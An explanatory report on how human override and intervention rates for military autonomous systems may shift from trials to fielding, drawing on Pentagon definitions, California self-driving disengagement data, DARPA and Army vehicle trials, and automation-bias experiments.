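# How Human Override and Intervention Rates Change as Military Autonomy Moves from Trials to Fielding

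## Control modes, overrides and the step from trials to service

Many military systems can carry out a task by themselves once a person has switched them on. Examples include missile batteries, armed drones, robotic trucks and the software that pulls a fighter out of a dive. Most of them leave a person some power to step in. An override is an operator's act that refuses, stops or reverses something the system proposes or is doing. Intervention is a broader term for any unplanned operator action that changes the system's behaviour. An override or intervention rate is the number of these acts divided by some measure of exposure, such as decisions, engagements, hours or kilometres.

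Override and intervention rates may change when a system leaves trials and ordinary units start to use it. This matters because officials approve the machine and its operator together. In a trial, the operator is competent, knows the system is being tested and half expects it to go wrong. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before they enter service. Those officials must verify that interfaces, training and doctrine have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a demonstration establishes what trained people can do with the system, but not whether a tired crew will still do it a year later. Militaries publish very few override rates for weapons, so much of the evidence has to come from test vehicles, laboratory experiments, interviews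 and accident inquiries.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, that an update which significantly weakened safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked what would offset those risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ran out in early September, but a brief search in early December 2026 found no published replacement. The definitions below are therefore those of January 2023 and may change.

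### One engagement in three control modes

In a hypothetical case, a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar detects an object 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to classify the object as a cruise missile. An interceptor must launch at least 40 seconds before the object arrives to hit it in time, which leaves the operator 50 seconds. The object is actually a friendly aircraft with a broken identification transponder.

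In approval mode the software puts a recommendation on the screen and waits. It fires only if the operator agrees. If the operator spends those 50 seconds looking at something else, the aircraft lands safely. (Had it been a real missile, the same lapse might have cost the airfield its runway.)

In veto mode, the screen shows the same label beside a countdown, and the interceptor launches when it reaches zero unless the operator stops it. If the same operator is distracted and the target is a friendly aircraft, the launch goes ahead and the crew is killed.

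The third possibility is operation without supervision. The crew chose a sector and target types that morning, turned the battery on and left it running with nobody watching the screen. Their last decision came hours before the aircraft took off. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats the user's lack of knowledge at activation about the specific target, and about when and where force will be applied, as the core problem with autonomous weapons. A supervisor would not know these details at activation either, but would have a chance to act once they became clear.

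Approval mode protects the aircraft when the operator is absent, but much less when the operator agrees to every recommendation, including those that other evidence on the screen contradicts. Psychologists call this automation bias, and for the aircrew the outcome is the same as in veto mode with no operator present.

### How the American definitions fit

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

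The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to the popular phrase human "in the loop", supervised weapons to "on the loop" and fully autonomous weapons to "out of the loop". According to the primer, the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and only secondarily on how sophisticated the technology is. Roughly, then, approval mode is semi-autonomous operation, veto mode is operator-supervised operation, and the unsupervised battery is an autonomous weapon.

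The fit is loose in ways that affect any count of overrides. The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target the operator picked before launch, so the operator may have nothing left to refuse once the missile is fired. One selection can also cover a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, though not a general class, such as every tank of one model. A single approval can therefore release half a dozen interceptors.

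The category applies to a weapon and its intended use, while the mode is often just a setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons are technically able to run with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. For such a weapon, a new order can remove the approval step without any change to the hardware or code. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, similarly argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a spectrum, and that a weapon's place on it depends partly on how people choose to use it. Their examples are the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s and which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster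 than any human.

American policy does not require approval mode, though some officers have thought it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this wrong, and the 2023 revision of the policy did not add such a rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" does not mean manual control, and can mean broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. Commanders can therefore reconsider the use of approval mode after a trial, subject to whatever approvals the new use requires.

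The 2023 text still defines an operator as a person, although it dropped "human" from the older phrase "human operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A second program that vetoes the first therefore does not count as an operator.

### What counts as an override

The forms of override open to the battery's operator depend on the mode, and so does the meaning of silence.

| Control mode | If the operator does nothing | Overrides available |
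|---|---|---|
| Approval | The battery holds fire | Refuse the proposal; abort the interceptor in flight after a mistaken approval; take manual control; switch the system off |
| Veto | The battery fires | Stop the countdown; abort in flight; take manual control; change to approval mode; switch the system off |
| No supervision | The battery fires | Switch off or recall by remote link, if one exists and somebody is there to use it |

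An abort in flight requires an interceptor that can receive and act on a command after launch. In the hypothetical case, this capability gives the operator up to 40 seconds on top of the original 50.

Whether a takeover or mode change counts as an override, an intervention only, or neither depends on why the crew made it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an interface as the place where an operator monitors a system, adjusts its settings, deactivates it or overrides it by taking manual control. Many of these actions are routine. If the crew leaves veto mode because the software has just begun a countdown against a friendly aircraft, the change is an override. If the crew leaves it because a nearby radar is malfunctioning and nobody trusts the picture, the change is an intervention only, because it reverses no particular decision. If the crew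 switches to approval mode at 18:00 because the timetable calls for it, the change is neither.

Switching the system off is the bluntest override because it leaves the airfield without the battery's protection. An operator may reasonably hesitate to do that over a single doubtful track, so an off switch is a poor substitute for a veto button, even though both let a human intervene in a loose sense.

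Two borderline cases can distort a log. In approval mode, a proposal may lapse without an answer, so the log must show whether the operator declined it or never saw it. The second case is a refusal that the system prompted. The Department of Defense requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or to get more operator input before continuing. A "no" at that point comes after the system has already paused, so an analyst who counts it as an unprompted refusal will overstate how often operators catch the system's mistakes.

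### Why rates from different modes do not compare

Suppose the battery's software proposes 200 engagements over several months, and 10 of them are wrong. In approval mode, the operators refuse 8 of the wrong proposals and, out of caution, 4 sound ones. That makes 12 overrides in 200 decisions, a rate of 6 percent, with 2 missed errors (wrong decisions that no operator overrode).

In veto mode over the same months, the operators stop 5 of the wrong launches and none of the sound ones, because halting a countdown against what may well be a missile is harder than withholding approval. The rate is 2.5 percent, and the operators miss 5 errors. Someone who compared the two rates without knowing the mode would conclude that the software had improved, although it is just as bad as before.

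These figures are made up, and real crews might behave differently, but the modes would still produce different records. Approval mode can record an answer and a response time for every proposal an operator takes up. Veto mode records only objections, so an operator who looked hard and agreed leaves the same blank as one who was asleep. A crew that switches from veto to approval at the start of a raid may log one action that governs the next forty decisions. In unsupervised operation, the override rate is zero because nobody had an opportunity to override, so it is not evidence about the quality of the decisions.

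### What changes between trial and service

In the Department of Defense directive, fielding means putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", regardless of how it was acquired. Even an unfinished prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war.

Once a system enters service, different people usually operate it. A trial can use hand-picked crews, with the engineers who built the system in the next room. A battery in service relies on whoever is in the unit, including some people who took their last training course long ago. The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained and to review that training periodically, which helps but does not replace having the engineers nearby.

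The operator's job also changes, from looking for faults during trials to protecting an airfield from missiles in service. Finding a fault in a trial is a success, but an operator in service who vetoes a sound interceptor launch may have to explain why a missile hit the airfield.

Routine service is also mostly uneventful. Testers pack many engagements into a day because they need data, while a deployed battery may wait weeks for its first real target, with operators on shifts of many hours, and then face a dozen tracks at once. The one engagement an operator most needs to refuse might come in the eleventh hour of a quiet night, and short trials don't reproduce those conditions.

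Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire, can also change. Under the directive, reviewers check a system against the rules that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Before a war starts, they can only anticipate its rules, and the actual ones may be looser or tighter, which would change what an operator is entitled to refuse.

The time available to the operator can shrink abruptly. If the object in the invented case flies at 500 metres per second instead of 300, it arrives in 60 seconds. Classification still takes 10 seconds and the interceptor 40, so the operator has 10 seconds instead of the 50 available in the trial. An enemy will look for such conditions. Gallego raises a worse possibility, that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Errors caused this way may not resemble those the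 crew practised on.

The directive addresses some of this drift. It requires a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding to catch changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures, and its list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction.

### Why a rate falls, and why it rises

An override rate may fall after fielding because the system errs less, as engineers correct the software and commanders learn where it works badly and stop using it there. It may also fall because operators check less. Puscas lists over-trust among the inherent risks of working with autonomous systems, and experimenters have studied a form of it called automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. Or operators may lose the chance to intervene because targets come faster, one person now watches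 four batteries, the radio link drops, or an order has moved the crew from approval to veto. All of these can produce the same override rate, so a fall in the rate does not by itself show that the system has improved.

Override rates also rise. A battery that moves to a region with heavy civilian air traffic may start to raise false alarms that never occurred in its trials, and operators are right to refuse them. New decoys or a flawed software update can have the same effect. Rates also climb through under-trust, which Puscas sets beside over-trust. After a few bad experiences, operators begin to refuse sound proposals along with wrong ones, and the defence gets worse. After an accident such as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders may tighten the rules or order crews out of veto mode. Every launch then needs a person's approval, so the log begins to include refusals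 that crews had no time to make in veto mode, even if the software is no worse and the crew no more alert than before.

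## Counting interventions in trials of vehicles and aircraft

Trials of vehicles and aircraft produce more countable interventions than trials of weapons. When a safety driver takes the wheel, everyone on board can see it and the vehicle's computer can record the time. But two teams could run the same truck over the same ground and report very different intervention rates if they used different definitions of an intervention.

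### What goes into the log

Suppose a robotic truck stops in front of tall grass that its software has mistaken for a rock. The safety driver, who sits in the cab to take over if something goes wrong, waits a few seconds, loses patience, drives around the grass and switches the autonomy back on.

The log should record who started the takeover. Here the driver did, so it was an override. If the software had been unable to continue and requested help, the takeover would have been an intervention but not an override. California has required companies to report takeovers of self-driving test cars since 2014. Crowe (2021) noted in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that the reports for 2020 were the first in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published who had started each takeover.

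Some changes of control are routine and belong in neither count. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan to test a neural-network flight controller on an aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. An engineer turns the controller on for each test point (one planned segment of flight) and off at the end, and the safety pilot then flies the aircraft to the next one. A log that recorded only who had control would show many handovers even if nothing went wrong.

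The reason for a takeover also matters, because engineers need it to know what to fix. The reporting form in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, has categories for software and hardware faults, other road users, weather, road and traffic conditions, construction, lost communications, emergencies and collisions. The misread grass is a software fault, but the form has no category for the driver's impatience, which was also a reason for the takeover.

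Establishing whether the takeover was necessary is harder. The truck's software might have correctly identified the grass after a minute. Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data into a simulator and let the software continue from the moment the driver stepped in, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy, particularly if other vehicles would have reacted to what the truck did next. A company also has an interest in concluding that an embarrassing takeover was unnecessary and leaving it out of the count. The 2026 Californian rules prevent this by requiring companies to report every relevant system failure, whatever their simulations predict. A test team can reasonably keep two counts, one of all takeovers and one of those that appear from simulation to have prevented harm, provided it publishes both.

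The team then has to choose what to divide the number of interventions by. Distance is a natural choice for judging the machine, while interventions per hour better reflect the operator's workload. The two rates can move in opposite directions. A vehicle that needs help every 10 miles needs it every 30 minutes at 20 miles per hour and every 20 minutes at 30, so a faster vehicle can need slightly less help per mile and still make more work for its operator. A commander may care most about the rate per mission, because one stop interrupts a supply run whether it is 5 kilometres long or 50.

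In convoy trials, the intervention rate also depends on whether distance is counted for the whole convoy or for each robotic vehicle. If one crewed truck leads four robotic ones for 100 kilometres and a soldier has to step in once, the rate can correctly be reported as one per 100 kilometres of convoy travel or as one per 400 kilometres of robotic driving, which looks four times better.

Yearly totals also don't show when takeovers happened. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a cleaned set of Californian records from December 2017 to November 2019 that gives the time of each takeover and monthly mileage. An analyst can use such data to check whether the rate jumped after a software update or fell because the company stopped using its worst-performing vehicle.

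### Off-road robots and Army trucks

*The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments with off-road robots by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They totalled 296 runs, 130 kilometres and 110 hours. Emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22 over the programme. By the end, the most reliable robot typically covered 90 percent of the distance in desert terrain autonomously, at 66 centimetres per second, a slow walking pace.

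The test design is as valuable as the results. A group independent of the developers ran the tests, the teams knew little about the courses in advance, and the operators did not see the ground until testing was over. An operator who has walked the course can stop the robot well before a ditch, or relax on stretches known to be easy. Blind testing removes that knowledge, so the stop rate depends more on the robot.

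DARPA's later off-road programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), began in 2021 and aimed at driverless combat vehicles that could keep pace with human drivers. DARPA (2022) described a first experiment of more than 40 runs of about 2 miles each, at just under 20 miles per hour. In March 2023, according to Army Technology, the teams completed more than 55 runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles, at up to 25 miles per hour. DARPA (2024) reported that in the fourth experiment the vehicles covered more than 150 miles with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour. The teams had never operated in those training areas or seen sensor data from them, and had no practice before the official courses began.

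That is good evidence of faster driving over longer courses, but it does not show how often a person intervened. The vehicles had no one inside, but in 2023 a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. The published totals also include only completed runs, not the number attempted. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle*, the next phase was to test the software over longer courses "with fewer interventions", so someone was presumably counting them. A search found no published intervention rate for any of the experiments.

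RACER reached soldiers in late 2025. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes an engineer brigade using the heavy version in October to carry an explosive line charge used to clear minefields. In November a cavalry regiment sent the lighter vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California. DARPA described the second event under the heading "No Babysitter Needed" and wrote that the autumn's tests had shown the vehicles navigating complex terrain without human intervention. It gave no distances or counts for either event, so the claim might cover every run or only the successful ones. Neither event was fielding in the Pentagon's sense. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that DARPA is positioning the technology for transfer to regular military programmes.

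The Army's Leader-Follower trucks came closer to ordinary use. A crewed truck drives in front and leaves a trail of electronic breadcrumbs, which the trucks behind it use to copy its movements (Military Times, 2021). The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* reports that in September 2020 the Army began fitting the equipment to every truck in the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for a year-long demonstration. A later article on vLex reported that, more than two years after its first instruction, the unit had 60 equipped trucks and was training its own soldiers to use them.

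These are close to the conditions in which override habits should change. The drivers were an ordinary transport company with their own trucks, and experienced soldiers were passing on shortcuts they had learned along with the official procedure. Logs from the first month and the second year could have shown whether habits changed, but a search found no intervention rate from any point in the company's use of the trucks. It also found none for the more than 3,000 miles of robotics testing at the Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2021, which Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* mentions. Those miles covered two versions of the software and three types of vehicle, so a combined rate would have been hard to interpret anyway. The Army's own article claims that the trucks can drive on any surface, in any conditions, as if every one had a full crew. Nobody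 outside the programme can check that without a count of how often a soldier had to climb into a follower.

The Army has since moved on to a successor, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. According to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, an article from the supplier side, the Army narrowed the competition to two companies in 2025. It planned to choose one by fiscal year 2026 and then work towards a first operational unit.

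The search did not cover trials of unmanned vessels or the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Army's programme for uncrewed armoured vehicles, so intervention rates for those may exist.

### Aircraft with a safety pilot

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what the safety pilot was thinking during a Canadian trial of such an aircraft, which can fly with or without a person aboard. They reviewed about 200 hours of data from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft was a small two-seater fitted with autonomy software from Ribbit, a company that employed several of the researchers. Others worked for Canada's defence research agency and its air force.

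Two test pilots and three engineers watched synchronised cockpit video and flight data from tests they had flown, and rated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation demanded. In Wang and colleagues' model, the pilot intervenes when the demand rises above the trust. Either can change by itself, so a pilot may take over from a machine that is performing as well as it was a minute earlier.

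The demand was lowest on the ground and highest during landing. The pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch at takeoff and moved it away in level flight. While taxiing, pilots sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, though the engineers thought the system was working properly. A simple count of interventions would have counted those takeovers against the software. The pilots also tolerated more violent test manoeuvres when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

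This is weak evidence about trust, because five people judged their own feelings, in some cases years later, from recordings that showed how each flight had turned out. The hand positions are better evidence because they were filmed at the time. The material the crew reviewed included the number and timing of disengagements, but the paper gives no rate and notes that the technology is proprietary. Even a rate over all 200 hours would have been of limited use, since it would have averaged a few tense minutes of landing with long stretches of cruising. It would be more useful to record takeovers per landing and per hour of cruise.

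The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that US Air Force test pilots use to try out autonomy software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights on it between 9 and 20 September 2024, in which a program called Guardrails completed all 14 of its test points, meaning that it kept the aircraft within set limits each time. Guardrails does this by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, and in some of the tests the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The software was therefore overruling the human, which is the reverse of a safety pilot's role.

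Takeovers by the safety pilot are counted separately, so that score does not show that there were none. The search did not cover the X-62A's wider record of safety-pilot takeovers. If that record becomes available, it will be important to know which test points it covers, because pilots deliberately testing a limit produce different numbers from pilots on a routine sortie.

### California's self-driving cars

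The largest public series of intervention counts comes from civilian cars. Companies that test autonomous cars on California's roads have had to file yearly reports of disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and the safety driver takes control. Each reporting year ends on 30 November. In the table, the figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Crowe. Those for 2025 come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release in which Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, used DMV data.

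| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 29,945 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,596 | 1,627 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2,022 | 5,034 | 646 |

Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that Waymo had gone from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in the year before the table starts. 2020 was Waymo's sixth straight year of improvement. But by 2025 its cars needed a takeover about 50% more often per mile than in 2020, although Consumer Watchdog counts 2025 as better than 2024. Nuro also got worse, falling from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646. Zoox improved greatly, with 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles.

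I doubt anyone would conclude that Waymo's software was worse in 2025 than five years earlier.

It drove more than five times as many test miles, and by then the reports no longer covered much of its everyday driving.

Differing definitions also make disengagement counts hard to compare. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announces the latest figures, describes disengagements as takeovers caused by "a technology failure or other concern". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the broader reading would have reported many more events than one that followed the narrower. In 2020 Toyota reported a disengagement every 2.4 miles, over 12,000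 times Waymo's rate. The gap probably partly reflects what each company was testing and what it chose to record. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

The series also ends when trials become service, because California did not require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit. Waymo's driverless miles in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, with another 5 million in Los Angeles that year, according to company figures cited by IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute. All companies together reported about 4.5 million test miles in California for 2024 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The California Legislature passed a bill to extend the reports to deployed cars, *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), but the governor vetoed it that September.

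### Help from a distance

Removing the safety driver from a car ends takeovers from the driver's seat but introduces interventions by remote assistants. When a driverless car cannot interpret a road closure, it can request help from an assistant, who looks through its cameras and suggests a path. The car keeps driving itself throughout, so there is no disengagement, but by the definition used here the assistant has intervened if the suggestion changes what the car does. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants can also approve choices the vehicle proposes outside its normal behaviour, which amounts to approval mode for the hard cases.

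In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens and how often the human's answer changes the car's plan. All seven refused to give the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The trucking company Aurora replied that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that its numbers would be misleading because companies do not measure the same thing, which is a fair objection to ranking companies but a weak reason to publish nothing.

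In a more detailed letter accompanying Interiano's, Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 4 million miles of driving a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. Assistants therefore cannot be guiding every car continuously. The figure does not give a request rate, because an assistant may answer one question in seconds and spend the rest of the hour waiting, or answer dozens.

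An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to disengage the system and intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in California in all of 2020. The letter describes the reason for the difference as unclear. Much of it could be due to different definitions of a disengagement, or to the operator working on cars outside California, but one person's recollection is not enough to establish the cause.

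Remote help can also introduce errors. According to Senator Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The 2026 reporting rules

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules end disengagement reports, which the department considers to have given no meaningful insight into safety. Companies testing with a safety driver must instead report each takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers. The new reports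 are monthly and become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect.

The count will therefore probably fall even if the cars and their drivers behave as before, and combining the old and new series will show a false improvement. Companies must separately report hard braking and test mileage.

For driverless tests, the rules require a report when a car gets stuck. The report must state how long the car stood still before a person drove it, whether remote assistance tried to move it, and how it left the lane. In February the DMV had proposed collecting such reports from deployed cars as well. An army could use almost the same form for robotic trucks. In a convoy under fire, how long a truck blocks the road and how many soldiers have to leave cover to free it matter more than whether its autonomy disengaged.

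### What pushes a trial rate up or down

A test director's instructions to safety drivers can suddenly change the intervention rate. If drivers are told to take over at the first doubt, they record many interventions that were not needed. If the director wants to see how the software handles difficulty, drivers hold back and the rate drops, even though the trial has become more dangerous. Trial reports should include these instructions with the rate, but they usually do not.

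Caution also varies between people. A driver who has just had a fright will probably step in sooner for a while. The Canadian pilots took over from software that they thought taxied too gently, but a more patient pilot would have let it continue. Rotating drivers between vehicles helps show whether a difference in intervention rates comes from the driver or the vehicle.

Routes affect the intervention rate at least as much. Suppose a truck needs help once every 10 kilometres on rough tracks and once every 100 on gravel roads. A trial of 1,000 kilometres, with 800 on tracks, would produce 82 interventions. A transport company driving the same distance in service, with only 200 on tracks, would have 28. The rate would fall by about two-thirds with the same software and equally alert drivers. It would rise for a unit sent to worse ground than the testers used.

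Test miles can get harder as a company's cars improve. Once the company trusts its cars on familiar streets, it moves the safety drivers to new cities or to cars with unproven software, so the easy miles drop out of the series. This may be why Waymo's figure worsened after 2020, though that cannot be confirmed from the published totals. Waymo made a similar point about the 2020 reports, writing that its tests spanned so many vehicles, software platforms and environments that the rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

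If the software, routes, drivers and instructions stay the same, last month's intervention rate is a reasonable first estimate of next month's, and a planner can use it to decide how many people a convoy needs. The logged reasons for interventions are often even more useful. A truck that keeps stopping for tall grass in Louisiana will probably stop for it elsewhere.

Predicting accidents is much harder. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews one analysis of the Californian data that found an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements. That ratio is a poor basis for predicting accidents from a military trial's takeovers, because it comes from cars with safety drivers whose job was to prevent accidents. It would be different with a distracted driver or none. The same review describes studies with conflicting findings on whether disengagements fall as autonomous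 miles accumulate.

Intervention rates from trials are least informative about the soldiers who will eventually supervise the vehicle. The log records only the takeovers that someone made, so when the software errs and nobody reacts, nothing is logged unless the vehicle hits something. A transport company could therefore receive a truck whose need for intervention has been measured well and still not know how often its own drivers will notice an error.

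## Experiments on operators who stop checking

In laboratory studies, experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they know how many an operator missed as well as how many the operator caught. But the participants are often students, a session lasts an hour or two, and a missed error harms no one.

### How checking fades

In the airfield battery example, the software has been right for weeks. The operator also answers a radio, keeps a maintenance record and watches a second screen. Checking the software's labels takes a few seconds each time and turns up no errors, whereas an unanswered radio call brings a complaint within a minute. The operator gradually pays more attention to the other tasks and checks the labels less often, without ever deciding to stop.

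The operator in that example had 50 seconds to stop a wrong launch. An operator who checks the screen every 20 seconds will look at least twice in that time, but one who checks every 200 seconds has only a 25 percent chance of looking at all, unless a buzzer or a colleague prompts them. Even then, they may have too little time left to work out what is wrong. Because failures are so rare, an operator can check less often for weeks without a bad result that would correct the habit.

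Checking an automated system too little is called automation complacency, but a missed failure does not prove it. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor instruments, pointed out that an operator with several displays will miss some events even with the best possible pattern of glances. To show complacency, an experimenter has to know how much checking would have been right. For a weapon, that depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how often errors occur. An error rate of one in 10,000 might justify almost no checking of a spam filter but a great deal of checking of a missile battery.

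An operator with automation bias looks at the screen and accepts the "missile" label even though the track is climbing steadily along a civilian air route. An operator who has lost skill doubts the label but, after a year of leaving classification to the software, can no longer read a raw track quickly enough to be sure. Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill all appear in a log as the same missed error. A lighter workload would help with complacency but would not restore lost skill, which takes practice by hand.

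### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a simple flight simulation. The volunteers kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunction the software missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some volunteers, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two.

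Volunteers detected 33 percent of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly all the failures with either kind of software. Constant reliability therefore produced complacency only when the volunteers also had other tasks.

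A trial resembles the variable condition because engineers load new versions of the software, faults disappear in one place and turn up in another, and operators do not know what to expect from day to day. Routine service is more like the constant condition, with extra duties added. If the experiment's results carry over, operators should catch a smaller share of errors after fielding, even with the same software and crew.

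The size of the drop is much less certain. Even the better software in the experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so volunteers encountered failures every few minutes. A fielded weapon might go months between serious errors. Operators would probably do worse with rarer failures, but this experiment did not test that.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

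Later reviews have mostly supported the findings on reliability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, qualified these findings by finding that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once the software went from analysing information to selecting an action, which on the battery means going from labelling a track to proposing a launch.

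The 2010 review's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias looks weaker now, partly because of recent experiments with military cadets.

### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students and 423 online participants played the operator of an armed drone. They first saw images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Then, in each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and it chose its answers at random.

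When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and the online participants 67.3 percent. They reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9 and 66.7 percent of cases, respectively. The students' accuracy dropped from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after a disagreement, and the online group's from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The students responded similarly whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Both groups were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round.

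These numbers are alarming, but the set-up made deference fairly reasonable. Participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory, and those who deferred had been less confident in their initial answers. Participants never learned who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Without a human adviser for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting and say that future work should use people with military or police experience.

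For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Human analysts persuaded more respondents to change their answers than algorithms did when both were described as extensively tested, but fewer when both were described as still in testing.

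Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middle scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. People who know a little about AI seem to defer to it most. If that holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course could make a crew easier to mislead than no course.

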